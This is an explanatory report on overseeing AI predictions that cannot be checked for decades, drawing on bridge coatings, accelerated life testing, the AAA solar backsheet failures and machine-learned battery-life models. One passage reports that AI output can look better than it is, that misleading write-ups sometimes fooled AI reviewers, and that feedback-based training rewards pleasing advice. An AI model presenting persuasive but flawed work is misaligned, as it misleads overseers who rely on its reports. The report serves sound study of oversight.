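# Overseeing AI predictions that cannot be verified until long after decisions are made

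## Why a prediction that resolves decades later is hard to oversee

Institutions often act on predictions that nobody can check for decades. Engineers estimate how long a material will last, drug regulators judge whether a treatment is safe over a lifetime, and climate scientists project temperatures for the 2070s. AI systems now make these kinds of predictions too, and overseers must decide how far to rely on them long before anyone learns whether they were right.

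Suppose a road agency must choose the paint for a new steel bridge this year, and an AI system predicts that a new coating will protect the steel for 50 years without major repair. The usual choice is a three-coat system with a zinc-rich primer. Such systems replaced lead paint in the 1970s and can last up to 30 years before they need a major touch-up, according to the Federal Highway Administration (2012). The new coating would save the agency at least one round of costly work if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the bridge may start to rust in the 2040s, when the agency has budgeted nothing for major repairs.

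A prediction's *resolution* is the observation that shows whether it was right. If the coating holds, resolution will come in 2076. The *verification delay* is the time between the decision that relies on a prediction and the prediction's resolution, which is 50 years in this case.

### What the delay takes away

The answer comes too late for the agency to correct its decision. By 2076, it has probably used the same paint on many other bridges. If the coating peels in its eighth year, the claim resolves that year and inspectors can act, but a claim that the coating will last 50 years can't be confirmed until all 50 have passed. This difference distorts the record. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) studies how to evaluate models when the correct answers arrive late. It points out that if the delay depends on the answer,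 the answers already available over-represent whichever outcome shows first. Ten years from now, any of this year's 50-year coating claims that have resolved will be failed ones, however good the predictor is.

The delay also removes the data needed to train or grade the predictor. Even for coatings long in use, good records are rare. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) reports that unbiased long-term field data are scarce, and mentions an earlier attempt to estimate coating life in ballast tanks by surveying vessel users, contractors and suppliers, some of whom sold paint. Forecasters also get little practice, since a whole career is too short to make and check a single 50-year prediction. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) observes that questions about the distant future allow few rounds of predicting, checking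 and improving.

By 2076, the people accountable for the choice will be gone too. The official who signed the contract will have retired, and the paint maker may have merged or closed. The AI system will probably be out of service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists November 9, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's current models. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An investigator in 2076 might therefore be able to run the model again and learn how the error arose, but the agency would still have nobody to hold to account.

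### Three ways to arrive at "50 years"

The AI system might be a statistical model fitted to past outcomes. *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025) reviews 20 empirical models from other states and countries, along with a preliminary machine-learning model of Texas bridge data. The weakness of this approach is *extrapolation*, which means applying a model beyond the times or conditions in which it was tested. The oldest zinc three-coat systems date from the 1970s, so past records can include few coatings that went 50 years without major repair, and none with the new chemistry. The model may also face *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those it is used in, such as hotter summers or a different road salt. Either problem can make a model wrong about this bridge even if it fits all the past ones well.

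The system might instead be an *emulator*, a machine-learning model trained to reproduce a slower physical simulation or observed data. The Texas review also describes mechanistic models, which represent processes such as corrosion, freeze-thaw damage and metal fatigue. Engineers could train an emulator on many runs of a corrosion simulation and check it today against new runs, but this would show only that the emulator matches the simulation. If the simulation leaves out a *failure mode*, a particular way a product breaks down, the emulator will leave it out too, and the check won't reveal the omission.

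A language model, the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT, could instead read the supplier's test reports and write a reasoned case for 50 years. The agency would then have to assess an argument with no fitted curve or simulation behind it. Developers train such models with a *reward signal*, a score used to make some answers more likely than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's ratings of the answers, and raters can't wait until 2076 to check the prediction. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI advice about users' lives, says that when the real outcome is slow and hard to observe, training substitutes signals that are available immediately, such as apparent helpfulness, and that raters may prefer advice that pleases them.

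An AI's memo supporting such a prediction can be persuasive and still have a gap in it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws mostly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer Anthropic's newest models. In that researcher's experience, the apparent quality of AI output was improving faster than its actual quality, especially in work that is hard to check. Having a second AI review the work helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer too. The researcher expected much of this problem to fade within a year, but thought it very likely to persist in tasks where experts often disagree and no program can verify the result. Judging how well an untried paint will last over 50 years is one such task.

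### Late answers and missing answers

*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines "verification latency" in a way that covers both claims that resolve late and claims that never resolve cleanly. For an input x whose true answer is y, the latency is V(x, y) = T(y) − T(x), where T(x) is the time the input arrives and T(y) is the time the answer arrives. If the answer never arrives, V is infinite.

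The prediction "This bridge will need no major repair before the end of 2076" cannot be confirmed for 50 years. "The new coating will cost the agency less than the old one would have" has no resolution date, because the bridge gets only one of the two coatings and nobody observes what the other would have cost. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same problem in questions about the effects of policies. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, cannot pay out on a causal effect alone because it cannot be observed.

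Decisions can also prevent an outcome from ever being observed. Prati and de Faria treat the availability of an answer as the product of two factors, each 0 or 1: whether enough time has passed, and whether anyone ever supplies the answer. If the second factor is 0, waiting longer does not help. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have defaulted. Similarly, if the agency follows AI advice to reject a rival coating, nobody will learn how long that coating would have lasted on that bridge.

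Careless wording also makes predictions hard to check, but this problem is easier to prevent. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, old long-range forecasts are hard to score because many are too imprecise to judge, few state a degree of confidence, and the information needed to check them may be hard to find. The road agency can record at the start which bridge the claim concerns, how much rust counts as failure, how and by what date inspectors will measure it, and the probability of success the AI system gives. This record would not show how the unused paint would have performed. To compare the paints, the agency would have to use each on similar bridges and maintain those bridges alike.

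### What a short record can show

When engineers cannot yet observe an outcome, they use a *proxy*, an early measurement that takes its place. In 2009 the Federal Highway Administration began looking for coatings that would protect steel bridges for 100 years with virtually no maintenance. Its laboratory put eight coating systems through 3,600 hours of accelerated weathering, and hung panels outdoors for 6 months at the Golden Gate Bridge and for 10 months in Virginia. Two of the eight failed unexpectedly early, and the agency concluded that none would last 100 years. A proxy can disqualify a product within months, but it is harder to use one to support a claim that a coating will last 50 years. Each hour of accelerated weathering would have to represent about 122 hours on a real bridge, and the test alone cannot show that it does.

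Another substitute for waiting is a *backtest*, a test of a model on past outcomes that its developers withheld from it. Climate scientists call it a hindcast. An engineer could hide all records after 1990 and ask a model how bridges painted in the 1980s would fare. Outcomes are hard to hide from a language model, since it may have read about them during training. *Hindcast* (2026) warns that such a test can measure recall rather than foresight. It proposes restricting the model's searches to a frozen archive from before the forecast date, and also running the model without the archive to isolate what it remembers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found many ways that later information leaks into these tests. They also doubt that results on test questions carry over reliably to real forecasting. Developers can't backtest predictions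 about a new paint at all, because there are no past outcomes to withhold.

Grading a forecaster requires knowing the outcomes of its predictions. *Calibration* is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the coatings it gives an 80% chance of lasting will last. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) measures calibration by grouping forecasts with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

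The *Brier score* grades forecasts one at a time. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare AI systems with human forecasters. The score is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the AI system gives the coating a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, its score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the coating lasts and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it fails. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the average score. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 90% scores on average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than the uninformed 50% guess, while an honest forecast of 70% averages 0.21.

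Suppose the predictor also has a thousand resolved one-month forecasts, each about whether a freshly painted bridge will still be free of rust a month later. Nearly all of the bridges will be. A predictor that answers 99% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0001 on each rust-free bridge, where 0 is perfect. These results barely distinguish a coating that will last 15 years from one that will last 50. None of the predictor's 30-year forecasts has resolved, so its average score on them is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Prati and de Faria warn that common software replaces such undefined values with a default, often 0, and they recommend reporting no value instead. A default of 0 would look like a perfect Brier score.

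Existing AI forecasters have been tested mostly on questions that resolve soon. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison involved some extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI bots in a direct contest that summer, but not by a significant margin. ForecastBench asks some questions at eight ranges from 7 days to 10 years. But a system joins its main ranking 50 days after submission, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in spring 2026 that only a fraction of the questions had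 resolved, mostly the shortest. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making this point, but ten-year questions from 2024 do not resolve until 2034. Separate evidence is needed to show whether skill at one month carries over to 30 years.

### Four questions to ask before the answer arrives

An institution that must act before a prediction can be verified can still ask what is being used in place of the missing outcome, what justifies that substitute, who will check the prediction later, and what happens if it was wrong.

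For the bridge, the stand-in might be a weathering test, a curve fitted to older paints or a language model's argument. The weathering test would be well justified if older coatings had been through both the laboratory and decades on real bridges, and those with more damage in the laboratory also had more damage on the bridges. Checking the forecast later requires a preserved copy of the original, and a budget and inspection schedule that outlast the present staff.

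In the usual paint standard, the international standards body ISO (1998) specified that a coating's durability range is not a "guarantee time". The highest range in the 2018 revision, as summarised by the paint manufacturer Sherwin-Williams, is "more than 25 years". A coating that failed in its thirtieth year would have met that range but fallen two decades short of the AI system's prediction, and the standard would give the agency no claim on anyone for the difference.

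## Accelerated life tests and the solar panels that passed them

Engineers often use accelerated life tests to predict how long a product will last. They expose it to harsher conditions than it will meet in use, record when it fails, and calculate how long it would have lasted under normal conditions. An AI system that predicts a material's lifetime will often depend on the same tests, because it either trained on their results or cites them. These tests have served many industries well, but in the 2010s a type of plastic sheet used on solar panels began to crack about 20 years too soon, even though it had passed the standard tests.

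### How a short test becomes a lifetime

To design an accelerated life test, engineers start with one failure mode and work out what causes it. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that make plastics brittle, ultraviolet (UV) light breaks their molecules apart, and repeated use wears out moving parts. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, half the bearings would fail within about 10 months, if the faster pace doesn't change how many loads a bearing can take.

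The engineers then raise the stress and wait for failures. *An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing* (Liley, 2015) works through a test of 40 samples of motor insulation with a maximum operating temperature of 130°C. Ten samples were heated in an oven at each of 150, 170, 190 and 220°C. At 220°C, five had failed by 504 hours. At 150°C, none had failed after 8,064 hours, or 11 months.

Engineers turn these times into a prediction by fitting a life distribution, a curve that gives the share of units that will have failed by any given age. Liley used the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve. The model assumes that a cooler oven moves the bell curve toward longer lifetimes without changing its width.

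The last step is to extrapolate to normal use. The fitted model gave a median life of 34,242 hours at 130°C, or 3.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 7.3 years. Liley warns that this interval does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of metal springs in which the choice of model made a large difference. One formula for the effect of stress implied that 10% of the springs would fail by 900 million cycles, while another implied that 10% would fail by 84 million. The data favoured the first formula but could not rule out the second.

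### The Arrhenius calculation

An *acceleration factor* is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of a harsher test represents. The weathering test for bridge coatings would have needed a factor of about 122 to support a 50-year claim. When the stress is heat, engineers usually calculate the factor from the Arrhenius relationship, a formula from the late 1800s for how temperature changes the speed of a chemical reaction:

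AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need to react. The higher it is, the more a rise in temperature speeds up the reaction. Boltzmann's constant, k, is about 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin.

Suppose a plastic part will spend its life at 40°C and a laboratory tests it at 85°C. In kelvin these temperatures are 313.15 and 358.15, and the difference between their reciprocals is 0.000401. Dividing by k gives 4.66. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the exponent is 0.7 × 4.66 = 3.26, and the acceleration factor is e^3.26, or about 26. A test of 1,000 hours, which takes six weeks, therefore represents about three years of use.

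| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 test hours represent | Test time needed for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | 16 | 1.9 years | 18 months |
| 0.7 eV | 26 | 3.0 years | 12 months |
| 0.8 eV | 41 | 4.7 years | 7 months |

To claim a 25-year life, a manufacturer that assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV needs to run the test for about 8,400 hours. If the true value is 0.6 eV, those hours represent less than 16 years, and if it is 0.8 eV, they represent about 40. The laboratory could be wrong by about a decade or more even if it measured every temperature and failure time correctly.

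Engineers often know the activation energy less precisely than this. Escobar and Meeker describe an electronic part whose activation energy, based on past experience, was between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, so the acceleration factor for a test at 120°C and use at 50°C could be anywhere from 13 to 46. They also note that most products age through several reactions at once. The formula can still work if one slow reaction determines the overall rate, but in most applications engineers can't fully verify that one does.

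Paints and coatings may respond much less to heat than the example assumes. Kempe (2023), in *Experimental Considerations for Estimating Degradation in PV Modules*, cites data on 50 coatings in which a 10°C rise sped up degradation by a factor of 1.41, give or take 0.23. Between 40 and 85°C, this compounds to a factor of about 5, with a range of 2 to 9. The 8,400-hour test would then represent about four and a half years instead of 25.

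Humidity adds further uncertainty. The common damp heat test keeps solar panels at 85°C and 85% relative humidity for 1,000 hours. Kempe, a scientist at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, calculates that 1,000 hours at 85°C can represent anything from half a year to 10,000 years outdoors, depending on the reaction and the climate. Some people in the industry nevertheless describe the test as equivalent to 25 years.

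### The failure that the test masks

If engineers use the wrong activation energy, they will predict the wrong lifetime even when they test for the right failure mode. Engineers can also measure one failure mode accurately but never see the one that determines how long the product lasts.

Suppose a part can fail in two ways. Its casing can turn brittle, through a reaction with an activation energy of 1.0 eV, or a metal contact can corrode, at 0.4 eV. In an oven at 85°C, the casing fails after 2,000 hours. The contact would have lasted 10,000 hours, but the engineers never learn this because every part has already broken. Raising the temperature from 40 to 85°C speeds up the casing's failure by a factor of 105 and the contact's by only 6.4. In normal use at 40°C, the casing would therefore last 24 years, as the engineers predict for the whole part, but the contact would fail after about 7.

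This is the masked failure mode, one of nine pitfalls that Kempe takes from *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998). Kempe adds that the usual way of measuring activation energies makes it more likely. If nothing fails during a test, the engineers have no failure data to fit, so they raise the temperature until something breaks. The first thing to break at very high temperatures tends to be whatever is most sensitive to heat, which may have little to do with how the product fails outdoors.

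Harsh tests can also cause failures that would never happen in use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of LEDs in which the samples at the highest temperature and current degraded in a new way. When engineers included those samples in the fit, the predicted lifetimes under normal conditions were physically impossible.

Test conditions can also slow a failure. A hot oven can dry out a sample and protect it from damage that needs moisture. In the early 1980s, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested ethylene vinyl acetate (EVA), the clear plastic that surrounds the cells in most solar panels. Bare samples spent 30,000 hours under strong UV light at 55°C without visible change, and the laboratory expected a life of 20 to 30 years. But these samples were open to the air, and oxygen bleaches EVA as it ages. Inside a panel, where oxygen is scarce, the plastic can turn brown. The world's largest solar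 plant at the time, built in California in 1983, lost 8 to 12% of its output a year. Investigators first blamed the browning, but later tests pointed to corrosion of the cells' metal contacts as a larger cause.

Several other pitfalls concern what is tested. A company may test carefully built prototypes and then sell mass-produced units, or replace a component without repeating the full test. It may also choose the worse of two suppliers after comparing their products in an oven, because the products fail in different ways outdoors.

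Such mistakes can be very expensive. Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, recalls that General Electric stopped testing a new refrigerator compressor after a year without failures. By 1987, more than a million were in service. The first failed after a year and a half, virtually all would eventually have failed early, and the company spent more than $450 million on replacements. In 1972, AT&T introduced a new lead-acid battery whose predicted life of 70 years came from an accelerated test. The company installed hundreds of thousands, and problems began in 1978.

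### Limits on how far a test may reach

Evans, a reliability engineer quoted by Escobar and Meeker, thought acceleration factors of 10 were reasonable and much larger ones were mostly "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". Kempe also sets the limit at about 10, and ideally between 6 and 10, because larger factors are likely to mask the failure mode that matters. At those factors, testing a 25-year claim would take two and a half to four years, and companies very rarely test for that long.

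Some industries have written limits of this kind into their standards. LEDs usually dim gradually, so their makers measure the light output for several thousand hours, fit a curve, and project when it will fall to, say, 70% of its starting value. The lighting standard TM-21 limits how far ahead they may project. According to ENERGY STAR's summary of the 2011 edition, a maker that tests at least 20 units may project up to 6 times the length of the test. With 10 to 19 units the limit is 5.5 times, and with fewer than 10 the maker may not use the method. A working group chose these limits after analysing 40 sets of data, according to LEDs Magazine's *The elusive life of LEDs*. The current edition is IES's *Projecting Long-Term Luminous, Photon, and Radiant Flux Maintenance of LED Light Sources* (2021). Hyperlite's *LM-80 vs. TM-21*, a lighting vendor's guide, gives the same sixfold limit for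 it. According to another article in LEDs Magazine, many companies break the rule all the time.

Under ISO 9080, the standard for plastic pipes, engineers test pipes under pressure at several temperatures, and the further the hottest test is above the service temperature, the further ahead they may extrapolate. About a year of testing can support a strength rating for 50 years at 20°C. This is far more than a factor of 10, and it is defensible only because engineers have long experience of how these plastics fail, which they would not have with a new kind of plastic.

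Drug regulators have been much stricter about shelf life. Under Q1E, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a company with good stability data could claim at most twice the period its long-term data covered, and never more than 12 months beyond those data. GMP-Verlag's *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline* reports that ICH published a single guideline to replace Q1E and several related ones on November 26, 2026. According to RAPS's *Convergence*, the draft of the new guideline still allowed limited extrapolation when data were short and also let companies use stability models.

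Applied to a 25-year claim, the LED rule would require a test of a little over four years, and the Q1E rule would require 24 years of data. For the 50-year bridge coating, the figures would be about eight years and 49 years.

A limit on extrapolation reduces the damage from a wrong curve or a wrong activation energy, but does little about a failure mode that the test never triggers. If UV light will destroy a plastic, testing it for longer in the dark won't reveal the problem.

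### The AAA backsheet

The backsheet is the plastic layer on the back of a solar panel. It keeps moisture out and insulates the electrical parts, so a crack can expose people to electric shock, cause electrical arcs, and let in water that corrodes the cells. Traditional backsheets have a core of polyethylene terephthalate (PET), the plastic in drink bottles, between two layers of fluoropolymer. Manufacturers have used this design since the 1980s with few problems, but fluoropolymers are expensive and hard to recycle.

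AAA was a cheaper and more recyclable alternative, with two thin layers of polyamide (a type of nylon) around a thicker core of polyamide, polypropylene and glass fibre. According to Kempe, it passed all the qualification tests in about 2009. The main standard for these tests, IEC 61215, includes the 1,000-hour damp heat test, repeated cycles between hot and cold, and a dose of UV light. Kempe calculates that the UV doses in this standard and a related safety standard equal only 18 and 71 days of standard sunlight. He describes qualification tests as minimum requirements for entering the market, and says they have to be short and cheap so they don't hold up the industry.

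Panel makers typically guarantee their products for at least 25 years. *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing* (Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues, 2021) reports that AAA backsheets cracked after as little as four years outdoors, and that more than 90% had failed within seven. By then, the industry had installed about 12 gigawatts of panels with AAA backsheets, or nearly 50 million panels at about 250 watts each. Owners had to replace whole panels and make large warranty claims, and the bankruptcy of the backsheet's manufacturer made this harder.

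The delay between installation and failure made the losses much larger. According to NIST, the US measurement and standards institute, many of the panels with polyamide backsheets were installed between 2010 and 2012. Even the earliest cracks, which appeared after four years, would have come too late to stop those installations.

The damp heat test was harsh enough, exposing panels to far more heat and moisture than they encounter outdoors, but it ran in the dark. When Uličná, Arnold and colleagues extended it to 4,000 hours in *Material characterization of seven photovoltaic backsheets using seven accelerated test conditions*, the PET cores of the traditional backsheets crumbled. Yet those backsheets have lasted for decades outdoors, where PET reacts with water extremely slowly. For this one reaction, Kempe calculates that 1,000 hours of damp heat equal about 530 years on an open rack in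 Miami.

### What cracked it, and why the tests missed it

Owen-Bellini and colleagues examined AAA backsheets from panels in Italy, China and Arizona. UV light had made the polyamide react with oxygen, which produces chemical groups called imides. Moisture then breaks the imides down into acids. The sample from the Arizona desert contained the most imides, probably because there was too little moisture to break them down. As these reactions progress, the polyamide cracks more easily, and cracks a few thousandths of a millimetre wide appear on its surface. In most of the samples, the polypropylene in the core had also become more crystalline, which may have helped cracks spread.

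Changes in temperature then pull the weakened backsheet apart. The researchers' computer model of a small panel showed the largest stresses at −20°C, when the plastics shrink and stiffen over the metal ribbons that connect the cells. Cracks over the ribbons start on the outside of the backsheet and work inward.

Some field panels cracked from the inside instead, along the gaps between cells. NIST's researchers suspected the EVA around the cells, which releases acetic acid as sunlight breaks it down. The acid can pass through the gaps to the backsheet. The researchers left strips of polyamide in acetic acid for five months, and these cracked much more than strips left in water or air. The damage depended on two components together, so testing the backsheet alone, for any length of time, could have missed it.

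Owen-Bellini and colleagues also compared single stresses with a combination. They kept one small sample in the dark at 90°C for 2,000 hours and another under UV light at 45°C for 1,500 hours. Neither showed much chemical damage. They also put two small panels through combined-accelerated stress testing (C-AST), in which a chamber applies UV light, humidity, water spray, mechanical pressure and voltage while the temperature moves between −20 and 90°C. The backsheet of one panel cracked all the way through during a 184-day test. That panel had received less than a quarter of the UV dose of the UV-only sample and spent about three-quarters as many hours at 90°C as the heat-only sample.

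With only one sample per condition, the experiment can't show exactly how much each stress contributed. But smaller doses of heat and UV light, combined with moisture and cold, did more damage than a larger dose of either heat or UV light alone. *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures*, an earlier paper from the same group of laboratories, also found that the combined test matched the changes in field samples more closely than other protocols did.

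An AI system trained on qualification tests in 2010 would have missed the problem too. It could have fitted every result perfectly and still predicted decades of service for AAA, and more results from the same tests would not have helped. Machine-learned models of battery life carry the same risk if they are trained only on laboratory failures. An AI that reasoned from chemistry might have done better, since EVA produces acid and acids attack polyamide. But it would have had no data from which to calculate a reliable lifetime, so its most useful output would have been a request for a different test.

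### Can the new test find unknown failures?

C-AST's developers already knew that AAA cracked outdoors when they showed that their chamber could crack it too. Reproducing a known failure helps screen similar materials, but a buyer of a new backsheet needs to know whether the test would reveal a weakness that nobody has seen yet.

Owen-Bellini and colleagues, who developed C-AST, write that it can detect degradation mechanisms that engineers did not know about in advance, including in new designs and materials. A conventional test requires engineers to guess which failure to look for and choose a stress that speeds it up. C-AST applies the main outdoor stresses together, so it can reveal a weakness that nobody predicted. It also keeps each stress within the range that occurs in nature, which reduces the risk of causing failures that would never happen outdoors.

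This is a good reason to expect C-AST to find more than the older tests, but the AAA study can't confirm it, because the failure was already known. The match was also incomplete, because the panel in the chamber cracked over the metal ribbons, while the field panels in the study with large cracks, from Rome and Bergamo, had cracked between the cells. Other researchers have seen cracks over the ribbons in the field, and Owen-Bellini and colleagues suggest examining a panel with such cracks to complete the comparison.

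The length of the test also limits what it can show. The panel in the chamber first cracked after roughly 163 days, about three weeks before its test ended. The earliest field failures came at four years, which gives an acceleration factor of about nine. At that rate, simulating 25 years in the field would take 2.8 years in the chamber, and surviving a six-month test would show only that a panel could last between four and five years. Other failure modes would have different factors. Kempe notes that acetic acid can stay trapped in a panel for 10 to 20 years, and damage that builds up that slowly might not appear in a six-month test.

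A stronger check would put new backsheets through the chamber, record which ones it predicts will crack, and wait to see which crack outdoors. Uličná and colleagues planned a similar check of their seven backsheets, comparing the laboratory results with natural weathering in New Mexico and Florida. Their laboratory tests, which were simpler than C-AST, already give some reason for caution. Backsheets with an outer layer of polyvinylidene fluoride have cracked early in the field, but the one in their study showed no cracks after 4,000 hours in any of the seven tests. It did show the chemical changes that other researchers had linked to cracking.

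Solar companies now want panels that last 50 years, the same lifetime claimed for the bridge coating. Predicting lifetimes would take years of work for every combination of materials, so Kempe expects companies to instead test for each major failure mode, learn from what breaks in the field, and make parts stronger than necessary wherever that is cheap. They would study in detail only the weaknesses that are expensive to avoid. He also recommends keeping small samples outdoors in real time to check that the laboratory is testing for the failures that actually occur.

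## Battery lifetimes predicted by machine learning

A laboratory can wear out a lithium-ion cell in months by charging and discharging it continuously. Researchers have therefore collected hundreds of records covering a cell's whole useful life, and machine-learning models trained on them can predict how long a new cell will last from data on its first few weeks. These predictions are often accurate for other laboratory cells. But typical warranties run for eight years on electric cars and ten on grid storage (Attia, Bills and colleagues, 2022, *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories*), and over that time batteries also age in ways that fast cycling barely tests.

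### From the first cycles to the last

One cycle is a charge followed by a discharge. A cell holds less charge as it ages, and researchers usually measure its life as the number of cycles until its capacity falls to 80% of the original. The models mainly use the voltage and current measured during early cycles. Ageing can change how the voltage drops during a discharge before it noticeably reduces the cell's capacity.

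Much of this work goes back to a 2019 study by Severson and colleagues, which Patil (2026) summarises in *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches*. Severson's team used 124 commercial cells and fitted an elastic net, a type of linear regression that gives little or no weight to uninformative inputs, to features of the early discharge curves. The test error was 9.1%.

Newer models cover many more kinds of cell. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) presents a neural network that predicts a cell's lifetime from up to 100 early cycles and a written description of its materials, maker, temperature and charging routine. The network was trained on 13 public datasets of lithium-ion cells. On cells withheld from training, its predictions were off by 15.1% on average, and further training on each dataset reduced this to 13.7%. Without further training, its error was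 high on sodium-ion, zinc-ion and large industrial lithium-ion cells. Further training reduced the error, but it required data from cells of those types that had already been worn out.

In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the battery maker Farasis, predicted battery lifetimes without waiting for the cells to wear out. They trained their method only on public data from small cylindrical cells and tested it on 123 large industrial ones. To make what the method learned from small cells apply to large ones, they fitted a physical model to the first 50 cycles of about half of the large cells and estimated 14 properties, such as how fast lithium moves through each electrode. They predicted the rest only from the temperature and the charging and discharging speeds. The average error for groups of similar cells was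 7.2%, and the researchers estimate that the evaluation would take 33 days instead of 1,333.

This is strong evidence that early measurements can carry over to a new design, but Zhang and colleagues defined the end of life as 90% of original capacity. The PBT researchers did the same for their industrial cells, because most had not yet fallen to 80%. A warranty that promises 80% also depends on how the cells decline from 90% to 80%.

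### The knee

Many cells lose capacity slowly for hundreds of cycles and then quickly. Battery researchers call the turning point a knee. Two cells with the same capacity today can have very different remaining lifetimes if one is close to its knee.

Attia and colleagues describe three ways in which a knee can develop. In the first, existing damage causes further damage, so the loss of capacity grows exponentially. Suppose the loss starts at 0.001% of a cell's capacity and doubles every 100 cycles. By cycle 100 it is 0.002%, far too small to notice, but by cycle 1,400 it is 16%. If the loss doubled every 120 cycles instead, it would be only 3% at cycle 1,400. A model would have to distinguish these two cases using early readings, when both losses are practically zero.

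A knee can also appear when a fast-growing problem overtakes the slow one that had determined the capacity, or when something inside the cell reaches a threshold. For example, an additive in the electrolyte, the liquid that carries lithium between the electrodes, may protect the cell until the additive runs out. A cell with enough additive for 900 cycles and another with enough for 1,500 could have identical capacities at cycle 100. Attia and colleagues warn that electrical measurements can't detect some of these changes.

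Early data do sometimes contain a warning. Most of the industrial cells in Zhang and colleagues' test degraded faster as they aged, unlike most of the training cells, and the predictions were still good. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (Pregowska and Marynowicz, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between the timing of the knee and the end of life across about 250 cells. That figure comes from complete ageing curves, which a forecaster wouldn't have, but the paper reports that the link remains statistically significant when the knee is estimated from early cycles only. Waiting for the knee itself gives little notice, since on average it came after more than 90% of the cell's life.

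Some models rule out a knee by design. Pamshetti, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Aware Modeling with Frequency Adaptive Learning for Battery Health Prognostics*, found that purely data-driven forecasts can drift over long periods, so they make the forecast follow a fixed formula for the capacity C after k cycles:

C(k) = a·exp(bk) + c·exp(dk)

With a and c positive and b and d negative, as the paper describes them, the capacity can only fall more and more slowly. The method updates the curve at every cycle and had lower errors than competing methods on two standard datasets, but a forecast made before the knee would miss it.

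### Ageing by use and ageing by time

Cycle ageing is the damage from charging and discharging. Calendar ageing happens even when the battery sits unused, mainly because a film grows on the negative electrode and consumes lithium.

A fast test ages a battery mostly through cycling and includes little calendar ageing. *Analysis of Lithium-ion Battery Cells Degradation Based on Different Manufacturers* (2020) reports that a Samsung cell fell to 80% of its original capacity after about 3,000 cycles at 35°C. Each cycle used 70% of the capacity, at a rate that would empty a full cell in an hour. Without rests, 3,000 such cycles take about six months. A driver who uses 70% of the battery every two days would take 16 years to complete them. The acceleration factor is about 34, more than three times the limit that Kempe recommends for accelerated tests, and the test leaves out more than 15 years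 of calendar ageing.

In the same study, cells from Sony and BYD lost up to 5.3% and 8% of their capacity in 30 months of storage at 35°C. The film slows its own growth as it thickens, so engineers often assume that the loss rises with the square root of time. Fifteen years is six times as long as 30 months, which would multiply the losses by √6, or 2.45, to about 13% and 20%. At that temperature, the BYD cell could reach the end of its life from storage alone.

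The square root is itself an assumption. *Assessing Modeling Fidelity for Long-Term Battery Energy Storage Planning* (2026) models grid batteries with capacity loss proportional to t^0.5 and a constant temperature of 25°C. Suppose a cell loses 2% of its capacity in its first six months. With an exponent of 0.5 it would lose 11% in 15 years, but with an exponent of 0.75 it would lose 26%. Three months into the test, the two curves would differ by only about 0.2 percentage points of capacity.

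Engineers then have to combine the two kinds of ageing. *SAGE* (2026), another model of grid batteries, adds them together. This is standard practice but ignores interactions, such as cycling making the film re-form faster. Madabattula (2026), in *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries through Consistent Parameterisation*, simulated both processes in a single physical model. The same type of cell took from 0.8 to 14 years to fall to 75%, depending on how it was used.

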